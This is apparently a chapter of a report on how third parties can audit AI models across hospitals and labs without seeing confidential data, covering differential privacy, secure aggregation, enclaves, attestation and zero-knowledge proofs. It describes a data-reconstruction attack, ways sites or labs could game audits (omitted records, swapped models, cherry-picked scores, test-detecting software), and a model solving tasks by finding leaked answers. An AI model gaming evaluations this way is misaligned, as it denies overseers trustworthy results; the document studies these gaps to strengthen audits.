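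In Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, a sequence of permitted requests was enough to recover individual records. The attacker uploads a column of known numbers *y* and asks for its covariance with a confidential column *x*:

$$\text{Cov}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i-n\,\bar x\,\bar y\Big).$$

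The attacker knows everything here except the values *x<sub>i</sub>*, so each answer gives one linear equation in them. With as many different columns as there are patients, the attacker can solve for every value. Huth and colleagues recovered the body mass index of 250 people in a synthetic data set, with a largest error of 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, using only requests that met DataSHIELD's thresholds. Adding new random noise to each answer would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could repeat it and average the results.

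Since then, DataSHIELD's default setting has blocked the function that uploaded those columns, along with others that could replace it. Sites also log every command. According to Avraam and colleagues, a multi-step attack tends to leave a recognisable pattern in the log, but a single-step attack looks like ordinary analysis. They recommend that people also check results before publication. Svennblad and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious analyst could still, in theory, recreate some individual data through an unusual sequence of commands.

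A one-shot audit avoids much of this risk because the auditor cannot choose the next request after seeing an answer. The hospitals still need to check all the tables together, since two of them may cover groups that differ by only one patient.

### The price of differential privacy

Filters stop only anticipated attacks, while differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal about one person but makes the results less accurate. Laplace noise with an ε of 1 has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, whatever the size of the count. If the number of cases is public and the hospital adds noise only to the number flagged, the resulting error in the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1.4 divided by the number of cases. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 80%.

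| Cases | Error from noise | Error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

At hospital C, with 50 cases, the noise added for privacy is small compared with the existing uncertainty. Below about 13 cases, the noise becomes the larger source of error. With five cases, of which the model caught four, the published sensitivity would exceed 100% about 18% of the time. Hospitals should not round such values down to 100%, because that would introduce a bias that pooling cannot remove.

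These figures are for a single table. When tables overlap, their values of ε add up. If hospital C wants to publish ten overlapping breakdowns with a total ε of 1, each gets an ε of 0.1 and ten times as much noise, so the error in its overall sensitivity rises from 0.03 to 0.28. Splitting patients into groups that don't overlap doesn't require this extra noise, since each patient affects only one count, but every group has fewer cases.

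The error in pooled results also depends on where the noise is added. Suppose 25 hospitals each have five cases in a small patient group, such as children. If every hospital adds its own noise, the pooled sensitivity has an error of 0.057 from noise and 0.036 from chance. If the hospitals could combine their counts securely and add noise only once, the error from noise would fall to 0.011. An auditor studying small groups should therefore ask for pooled results with noise added once, and keep the number of overlapping tables low.

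The difference between adding noise once and adding it separately at every site is larger for rare failures. If 25 sites together see no failures in 50,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 60 per million without noise. If the noised total is also zero, the limit would be about 73 per million with noise added once and about 260 per million with separate noise at every site.

Regression needs far more noise, because one patient affects many entries of the matrix. Hanada and colleagues add normally distributed noise with standard deviation

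$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where Δ is the most that changing one patient's record can alter the whole matrix. For *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* with *p* yes-or-no variables, they bound Δ by 2*p*. With 500 variables, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.001, each entry gets noise with a standard deviation of about 3,800. In a regression of missed cases, no count at hospital A can exceed its 1,000 cases, so the noise would hide everything.

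Huth and colleagues found that differential privacy stopped their attack but also prevented ordinary analysis. With a total privacy budget (ε) of up to about 1.1, calculating a single covariance used the entire budget, even with a lot of noise.

### Protected ways of computing the AUC

#### Adding noise

In DPAUC, each site counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at every threshold and adds Laplace noise to each count. The central computer adds up the noisy counts and calculates the area under the curve. The method protects each person's label, such as a diagnosis, but does not hide that the person's record was used.

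With 100 thresholds, the total ε must be split among 400 counts. If the total is 1, each count gets an ε of 0.0025 and noise with a standard deviation of about 570. Sun and colleagues tested this on 458,407 advertising records, where the true AUC was 0.770. With ten sites, the AUC averaged 0.769 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002. With 1,000 sites, each adding its own noise, the average fell to 0.746 and the standard deviation rose to 0.015.

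DPAUC gives much worse results on smaller data sets. In *FHAUC*, Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024) applied it with the same settings to 10,000 records at 15 sites. The AUC estimates averaged −8.7, although a real AUC lies between 0 and 1. The three hospitals have 15,000 patients between them, so DPAUC would probably be useless for their audit.

A score histogram avoids much of this noise because each patient appears in only one bin. Changing one diagnosis therefore alters only two counts, by one each, and noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 per count is enough for an ε of 1. For the three hospitals, that noise would give a typical AUC error of roughly 0.02 with 100 bins and 0.01 with 20.

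Another option is to add the noise to the diagnoses. In Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, each site flips every label with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>), which is 27% for an ε of 1. The flipped labels pull the AUC towards 0.5, and the central computer corrects for this with

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}}-(\alpha+\beta)/2}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

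where α is the share of apparent cases that are really non-cases and β is the share of apparent non-cases that are really cases. The sites can reuse the flipped labels for later evaluations without weakening the guarantee. At the three hospitals, about 80% of the apparent cases would really be non-cases, so the correction would also magnify chance errors about sixfold. The typical error would be around 0.03. The method also exposes the patients' scores, though in shuffled order.

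This noise is not meant to protect institutions. At any threshold, a site's true positives and false negatives add up to its number of cases. Baykara and colleagues averaged these noised sums over 100 thresholds and recovered a site's number of cases with a typical error of about 80, even with a total ε of 1, so the noise does little to hide the case count of a hospital with thousands of cases. On large data sets, the central computer could also estimate each site's AUC.

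#### Splitting records between servers

*ppAURORA* (Ünal, Pfeifer and Akgün, 2021) avoids noise by dividing the calculation between three servers. Each site splits every score and label into two numbers that each look random but add up to the true value. For example, a score of 73 might become 412 and −339. Two servers each receive one of the numbers. With help from the third, they merge the sites' sorted lists and calculate the AUC without seeing any score.

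ppAURORA calculates the AUC exactly, even when patients have tied scores. In a test on predictions of how leukaemia patients would respond to treatment, it gave an AUC of 0.693, the same as the ordinary calculation. ppAURORA also hides the numbers of cases and non-cases. The privacy guarantee fails if two of the servers share what they receive, so the hospitals need three operators they trust not to do so.

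Sorting is slow because the servers compare scores they cannot read, and the time grows almost with the square of the number of records. According to Baykara and colleagues, the version published in 2023 took about 1,400 seconds for 8,000 records from eight sites. With that growth, 15,000 patients would take about 80 minutes. In tests by Ünal and colleagues, servers in one data centre region were 12 to 14 times faster than servers spread over three cities.

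#### Calculating on encrypted counts

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In FHAUC, the sites share a secret key and send encrypted counts for an agreed set of thresholds. The central computer combines the counts and returns an encrypted numerator and denominator, which the sites decrypt and divide.

The method first disguises both the numerator and the denominator, because the denominator is the number of cases multiplied by the number of non-cases. A site that saw the denominator might be able to factor it and work out how many cases and non-cases the other sites have.

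In the 2024 tests with 100 thresholds, FHAUC's estimate was within about 0.001 of the true AUC, even with only 100 records. The central computer needed 0.68 seconds for 100 sites on a single processor core, excluding the time to set up the keys and encrypt the counts. A version that detects tampering by the central computer took about twice as long.

| Method | What it hides | Accuracy | Reported time |
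|---|---|---|---|
| DPAUC (2022) | Individual labels, to a limited degree | Good on 458,407 records, useless on 10,000 with 100 thresholds | None reported |
| ppAURORA (2021) | Scores, labels and site counts | Exact | 1,400 seconds for 8,000 records (2023 version) |
| FHAUC (2024) | Site counts and local AUCs | Within about 0.001 with 100 thresholds | 0.68 seconds for 100 sites |

FHAUC is the more practical of the two cryptographic methods for most audits, since its running time does not depend on the number of patients. Its weakness is that the hospitals share a key, so if one hospital passed it to the central computer, the computer could decrypt every hospital's counts. The auditor also has to get the AUC from the hospitals, because the central computer never has access to it.

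Encryption protects the figures that go into a calculation, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the result. If the hospitals publish an exact AUC for five patients, an attacker can look for the diagnoses that produce it. To prevent this, the hospitals would need to add noise to the result or avoid reporting an AUC for small groups.

### Secure aggregation and differences between hospitals

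When the auditor only needs sums, secure aggregation is simpler. The alert model missed 100 cases at A, 80 at B and 10 at C. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 417 for A and B, −250 for A and C, and 96 for B and C, the hospitals send:

| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 + 417 − 250 | 267 |
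| B | 80 − 417 + 96 | −241 |
| C | 10 + 250 − 96 | 164 |

The random numbers cancel out, and the total is 190. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that the values sent reveal nothing about the counts. With only two hospitals, each could find the other's count by subtracting its own from the total. With three, two hospitals could work together to find the third's count.

The auditor now knows that the overall sensitivity is 84.8%, but not that it is only 60% at B. A hospital with poor results might want to hide its own figure, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

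Some measures of variation can be calculated from sums alone. The statistic *Q*, which measures how far the hospitals are from their average, can be written as

$$Q=\sum_j w_j p_j^2-\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j p_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is a hospital's sensitivity and *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1 divided by its variance. In the example the three sums are 9,500, 10,750 and 12,257, which give the same *Q* of 71.7 as before. With one more sum, of the squared weights, the auditor can estimate the standard deviation between hospitals. A second round of sums gives the random-effects average and the prediction interval.

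This works well for 25 hospitals, but three are too few for the sums to conceal each hospital's figures. The auditor would have six totals: the cases, the flagged cases and the four sums used to estimate the variation. These would generally be enough to work out the six unknown numbers, which are the cases and flagged cases at each hospital. The auditor could then use the hospitals' sizes to match the figures to each one.

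Each hospital could instead submit a 1 if the model's sensitivity there is below 70% and a 0 if not. The total would show that one of the three falls short without revealing which. This could be enough for a public report, but not for an auditor who needs to find out why the model misses so many cases at that hospital and warn its doctors. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a site that has sent wrong figures.

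For a safety audit, hospitals should therefore normally let the auditor see each site's counts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only pooled results. Chen and colleagues' hospital rankings used a similar arrangement, with the coordinating centre seeing every result. Secure aggregation is more useful for finely divided tables, where single-site counts would be small enough to identify patients. Hospitals could let the auditor see each site's overall counts and use secure aggregation for the detailed breakdowns. They would have to ensure that nobody could isolate a small group by subtracting one from the other.

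### What European law allows out

European data protection law does not cover anonymous information, but information is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Removing names and adding up records may not be enough. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* notes that aggregates from federated analysis may count as personal data if they are vulnerable to inference attacks.

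The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, sets rules for reusing health records. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. The records may be reused to test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems. Approved users work with the records in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. The health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications, must review any data users want to download. An auditor who needs only counts can instead ask the access body for anonymised statistics, without seeing the records.

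The regulation does not set a minimum cell size, so a count of five or ten is not automatically anonymous. A table of the alert model's errors with at least ten patients in every cell would probably be acceptable if no one could derive smaller counts by subtracting it from another table, or another table from it. It would be much harder to justify releasing the ROC-GLM's noised scores, which include one value for each patient, or a SHIR Hessian with 142,000 entries calculated from the records of 86 people.

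## How a third party can check figures it did not compute

A rule that keeps patient records inside a hospital also prevents an auditor from checking the hospital's figures against those records. Research consortia can usually rely on the fourth premise, that participants report honestly, but a hospital or an AI lab under audit may benefit from reporting a false figure.

Suppose hospital A leaves out 50 of the 100 cases that the alert model missed. It then reports 900 flagged cases out of 950, and the pooled sensitivity rises from 0.848 to 0.883. If A records the 50 patients as non-cases, even its total of 10,000 patients stays the same. A's reported sensitivity is now 95%, but sensitivity also varies between hospitals that report honestly, so a high figure does not prove misreporting.

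An auditor has to verify the model, the completeness of the records, the code and the reported output. A false entry in any of them can have a similar effect. The true pooled sensitivity in the table is 84.8%.

| Item to verify | What a site could do | Pooled sensitivity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Model | B tests a newer version that catches 160 of its 200 cases, but keeps using the old one | 88.0% |
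| Records | A leaves out 50 of its missed cases | 88.3% |
| Code | A's program also counts 60 alerts that came after the diagnosis | 89.6% |
| Output | B types 170 flagged cases instead of 120 | 88.8% |

AI companies have a motive to submit one version of a model for an audit and deploy another, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in the audit (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

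A lab can also mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the best score. Even if all the versions had been equally good, the highest of 27 independent scores would be about two standard errors too high on average.

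### Code that the auditor writes

If the auditor writes the program, the site cannot choose a favourable definition of a correct alert. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets auditors work this way. The data owner loads the real data onto a server in its own cloud account. As in the Dailymotion pilot, the auditor writes a program using mock data, which have the same structure but invented contents, and if the owner lets the program run on the real data, the auditor receives only the result.

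OpenMined's entry in a UK government collection of AI assurance techniques, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, compares privacy-preserving audits with older kinds of audit. An auditor who takes a copy of the model may test a different version from the one in use. One who uses the company's interface can run only the tests it allows.

With PySyft, the auditor controls the code, but the owner keeps the data and the server. A company could load an incomplete log, or the output of a different model, and the auditor's program would still run normally. Beers and Toner say future versions could protect against deleted logs and switched models. The owner also sets the differential privacy budget, and so decides how precise the answers can be.

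The Dailymotion pilot was part of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and online services formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two New Zealand mosques. The first phase of the alliance's work on algorithms ended in November 2023. Four outside researchers sent Dailymotion and LinkedIn queries about logs of user interactions with their recommendation systems. One researcher compiled basic statistics on both platforms, and the others built their projects on these statistics.

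OpenMined concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The pilot supports the view that outsiders can get useful answers from confidential logs, but both platforms had volunteered, and the pilot did not test what would happen if a platform wanted to hide something.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave can take the calculation out of the site's hands. Before either party sends in anything confidential, it needs to know what software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how attestation provides this evidence:

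1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can tell whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file gives a different one.
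3. The chip signs the list of hashes. The signed list is the attestation report.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. It also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. If everything matches, the party sends its data through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open.

A hash is useful only if the parties know which program it belongs to. Developers can publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key each time it starts, so a cloud company could not read the memory's contents.

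The parties still have to trust the manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are closed. The guarantee also fails if the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together against a user. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) notes that earlier secure chips had known weaknesses, including vulnerability to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

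Attestation secures the code. It also secures the output if the enclave signs the result or sends it straight to the auditor, and it can secure the model if the parties agree on the hash of the weights beforehand. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft service already runs language models in protected machines and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). A hospital could use such a service to check that its chatbot has the configuration an auditor tested.

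Attestation cannot show that the records are complete. If hospital A sends in 950 of its 1,000 cases, the enclave will correctly calculate a sensitivity of 94.7% from them, and its attestation will still be valid. Attestation also doesn't stop a lab from making 27 attested runs and publishing only one. To prevent this, the auditor has to approve each run and receive every result directly.

#### The 2024 test

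In the 2024 trial with GPT-2, staff at Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. The test data were only five rows of a public set of biology questions. Both sides inspected mock versions, approved and signed the evaluation code, and could review a shared log of every action. The enclave then ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down.

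Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took just 71 seconds of that. Participants asked for a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

A test on five rows is too small to show how the method would handle a large evaluation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues expect that spreading a model over many chips would create new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about the model. During the test, people spent nearly all of the time reading and approving code, which faster hardware would not speed up.

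### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. It consisted of two separate evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps confidential. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second.

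AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content harmful in Singapore. Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, on a machine with one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them.

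In a double-blind test, the program that runs the model and the evaluator's analysis code can both contain trade secrets, yet each side wants to be sure that the other's code will not leak its data. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code. A companion tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two matrices, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

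Google did not manage to apply this to all of its code, because Gemini depends on proprietary components and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything that ran alongside its prompts. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it.

The attestation has two further gaps. First, outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Second, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and an enclave protects users best when the cloud company has no reason to cheat them. Nothing suggests that Google misused this position, but a regulator that wants evidence against a reluctant company should ask for another company's cloud or an independent verifier. Google Cloud notes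 that customers in highly regulated industries may require third-party attestation.

The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety. Most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined, and no outside team has described the same tests. The largest models also need many chips working together, which Trask, Messing and colleagues leave for future work. Still, the trial went well beyond the 2024 test because a company and two evaluators entrusted the system with material they had reason to protect.

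### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lab would first publish a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It would then run the model on the test questions and release the answers, along with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The lab could not feasibly construct a valid proof if it had used any other weights.

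The same technique works for totals. Hospital A could commit to its table of patients and prove that the table contains 1,000 cases, of which the model flagged 900, without revealing any rows. Such proofs secure the model, the code and the output, and nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. But producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and a proof cannot show that the table was complete when the hospital committed to it.

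Bucknall and colleagues discuss two 2024 proposals for this kind of audit, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Both keep the model secret but assume that its owner can see the whole audit, including the test questions. An auditor could safely use each question only once, because the lab might train on it afterwards.

In two-party computation, the vendor and the hospital exchange encrypted messages to jointly calculate the model's output without seeing each other's inputs. Soin, Bhatu and colleagues investigated this for medical images in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*. The method keeps the test confidential, but a hospital could still choose which images to submit.

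### MedPerf's checks on many hospitals

MedPerf relies more on people and less on cryptography. In the original design, described in *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), a model runs at the hospital without network access, and all models in a benchmark go through the same vetted evaluation code. The hospital's administrator must approve each run and each upload of results, and the software keeps a log. Owners of models and data register hashes of their files so others can later check whether a file has changed. Beyond this, the design relies on what Karargyris and colleagues call "social trust", for example within groups of hospitals that already have contracts with each other.

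Registering a hash helps most when the hospital does it before running the model. Hospital A can leave out 50 missed cases only if it knows which cases the model missed. If it dropped 50 cases without knowing this, about five would be missed cases, and its sensitivity would stay close to 90%. Early registration therefore gives good protection when a model is new to the hospital, but much less when the hospital already uses the alert model and has its old alerts on file.

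Letting each hospital approve its own uploads protects patients but also lets a hospital withhold a bad result. If B never sent its figures, the pooled sensitivity would be 940/1,050, or 89.5%, a larger distortion than the one from A's omission. An auditor can guard against this by publishing the list of participating hospitals before the test and reporting any that drop out.

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* reports on the brain tumour challenge, with 41 models at 32 institutions, and on smaller pilots for outlining brain tumours, outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation. The first two pilots used public data sets in place of real hospitals. Participants were mostly positive but complained about thin documentation and sparse error messages. Participants also received so little information about the data sets that organisers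 had to check by hand whether each one suited a model. MLCommons says a second brain tumour study had signed up 51 institutions by August 2024.

In August 2026, MedPerf added the option to run tests in enclaves on Google's cloud. Mitchell reports that the system must prove it is running approved code on the right hardware before it receives any patient data. The model still runs on someone else's computers, but neither the hospitals nor Google can see its code. The brain tumour researchers already use the new system with scans from several countries, and the results vary considerably between institutions.

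Of these trials, only MedPerf's brain tumour challenge is known to have combined test results from many sites. The Christchurch researchers studied two platforms but reported no pooled estimate. The tests with Anthropic and Google each covered a single model, and nobody combined AVERI's results with Singapore's. The published trials also involved willing participants, so they provide little evidence about whether an auditor would catch a site that misreports.

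### Records that never reach the calculation

Enclaves and proofs secure the processing of the records a site submits, but someone has to compare the submitted file with another source to find out whether any records are missing.

A third party can send an inspector who is authorised to see patient records, such as a doctor appointed by a regulator. The inspector draws a random sample of patients from the hospital's clinical system and checks whether each one is in the audit file. The sample must come from the clinical system because a sample drawn from the audit file could not reveal patients who were left out of it.

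The number of records the inspector needs depends on where the sample comes from. If A has left out 50 of its 10,000 patients, all of them missed cases, the inspector would need the following sample sizes for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

| Group sampled at hospital A | Share left out | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.5% | about 600 |
| Patients with the disease | 5% | about 60 |
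| Patients with the disease whom the model did not flag | 50% | 5 |

To draw the smallest sample, the inspector must match diagnoses against the alert log, but that is much less work than reading 600 records. This sample also covers the cases that a site has most to gain from omitting. An inspector who suspects that sites invent successes should also sample flagged cases.

A clean sample also puts an upper limit on misreporting. If an inspector checks 300 random cases from the three hospitals and finds none missing, the 3/*N* rule used for rare failures gives 95% confidence that the hospitals left out fewer than about 1% of their cases. Even if the model had missed every omitted case, a reported sensitivity of 84.8% would be less than one percentage point too high.

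An auditor can also compare A's figures with an outside registry. A cancer registry that lists patients by name can show exactly which of A's cases are missing from the hospital's file. The comparison is much weaker if the auditor knows only that A usually has about 1,000 cases a year. That number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so an honest hospital would report 950 or fewer about once in 17 years. Registries also have gaps. Some rely on reports from the hospitals under audit, and none include patients who were never diagnosed.

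AI labs have no equivalent of a cancer registry, but their customers can keep records. If a hospital saves its own copy of every question and answer, an auditor can check whether those conversations appear in the lab's log. A lab could also publish a hash of its log each day. If it later deleted embarrassing answers, an inspector who checked the log would find that it no longer matched the hash.

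| Remedy | Model | Completeness of records | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own code (PySyft) | No | No | Yes, if the site runs it unaltered | No |
| Enclave with attestation | Yes, if the parties agree on its hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the lab commits to it first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection of records | Partly, through version logs | Yes, within the sampling error | No | Partly, by recounting a sample |
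| Outside registry | No | Yes, for diagnosed cases | No | No |

The remedies work best in combination. A hospital could register the hash of its patient file, and an inspector could compare that file with the clinical system. The enclave would then accept only a file with the registered hash. The auditor would receive a total that approved code calculated from the inspected records, without seeing the records.

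### Can totals reveal a failure nobody anticipated?

Even when the totals are correct, an auditor can use them to answer only the questions that someone thought to ask. People disagree about whether auditors can do their job without seeing more, because deeper access can conflict with secrecy for both the hospitals and the labs.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let *P<sub>M</sub>* be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and *R<sub>M</sub>* the information that it requires from the evaluator. *P<sub>E</sub>* and *R<sub>E</sub>* are the same sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

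$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\varnothing,$$

so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the weights, for example, while the owner wants to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure that it stays within agreed limits.

#### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects model owners much better than evaluators. Most outside tests run through the company's own interface, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to record the questions. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

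A developer who knows which measure an auditor will use can spoil a test even if the questions stay secret. If the auditor will look only at sensitivity, the developer can lower the alert threshold until the model flags almost everyone. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. They suggest that the company might not have been able to build such software if it had known less about the test procedure.

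One objection to secret tests is that they are hard to scrutinise, so a poor evaluator could hide behind confidentiality. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection persuasive and propose accrediting evaluators and being more open about tests on less sensitive subjects. Another objection is that owners know their models best. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners could give evaluators more information about the model instead. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering known problems, but they would keep their independence.

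#### The case for deeper access

Someone who sees only a total cannot tell whether the model solved the tasks as intended. If a model solves 80 of 100 programming tasks, but found the answers to 20 of those 80 in a file the evaluator forgot to remove, the total is still 80. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that when a model solves a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, the test may no longer measure what it was meant to measure. It recommends that evaluators read transcripts to look for cheating, using AI tools to help with the volume.

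Casper and colleagues (2024), cited by Bucknall and colleagues, argue that evaluators can use stronger methods if they can inspect a model's weights, activations (the values a network computes while it runs) and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, so an evaluator can use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. An evaluator who can only query the model has to find such inputs largely by trial and error.

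Suppose 10% of the alert model's missed cases have a laboratory result in an unusual unit, which the model misreads. An auditor who split the counts by age, sex or severity would not find the cause. A doctor who read 30 randomly chosen missed cases would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one such patient, and would see three on average. This is a convincing argument for deeper access, because a few individual records can reveal a problem that nobody would have thought to look for in the totals. The auditor can then use the totals to measure how common the problem is across all the hospitals.

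An auditor can read transcripts while both sides keep their own material private, at least when the evaluator supplies the prompts. In the Gemini trial, AVERI read the model's individual answers without seeing its weights, and Google did not see the prompts. Logs of real conversations are harder to audit this way because they belong to users who never agreed to an audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. The inspector who checks hospital records could do this by reading a sample of failures and telling the auditor which new counts to request.

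Companies and evaluators conflict most over access to a model's internals, which can help a competitor reconstruct the model. An enclave could run the evaluator's code on a model's activations and release only the findings, but the trials with Anthropic and Google tested only the model's answers. Until someone shows that an enclave can analyze the internals of a large commercial model this way, evaluators who need them depend on the company's goodwill.

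Companies can also decline an audit, since outside evaluations are mostly voluntary. Beers and Toner note that owners could veto every research question in the deployments they describe, and they recommend legislation that would require companies to cooperate with important research. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations on its behalf. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful once companies let evaluators in.
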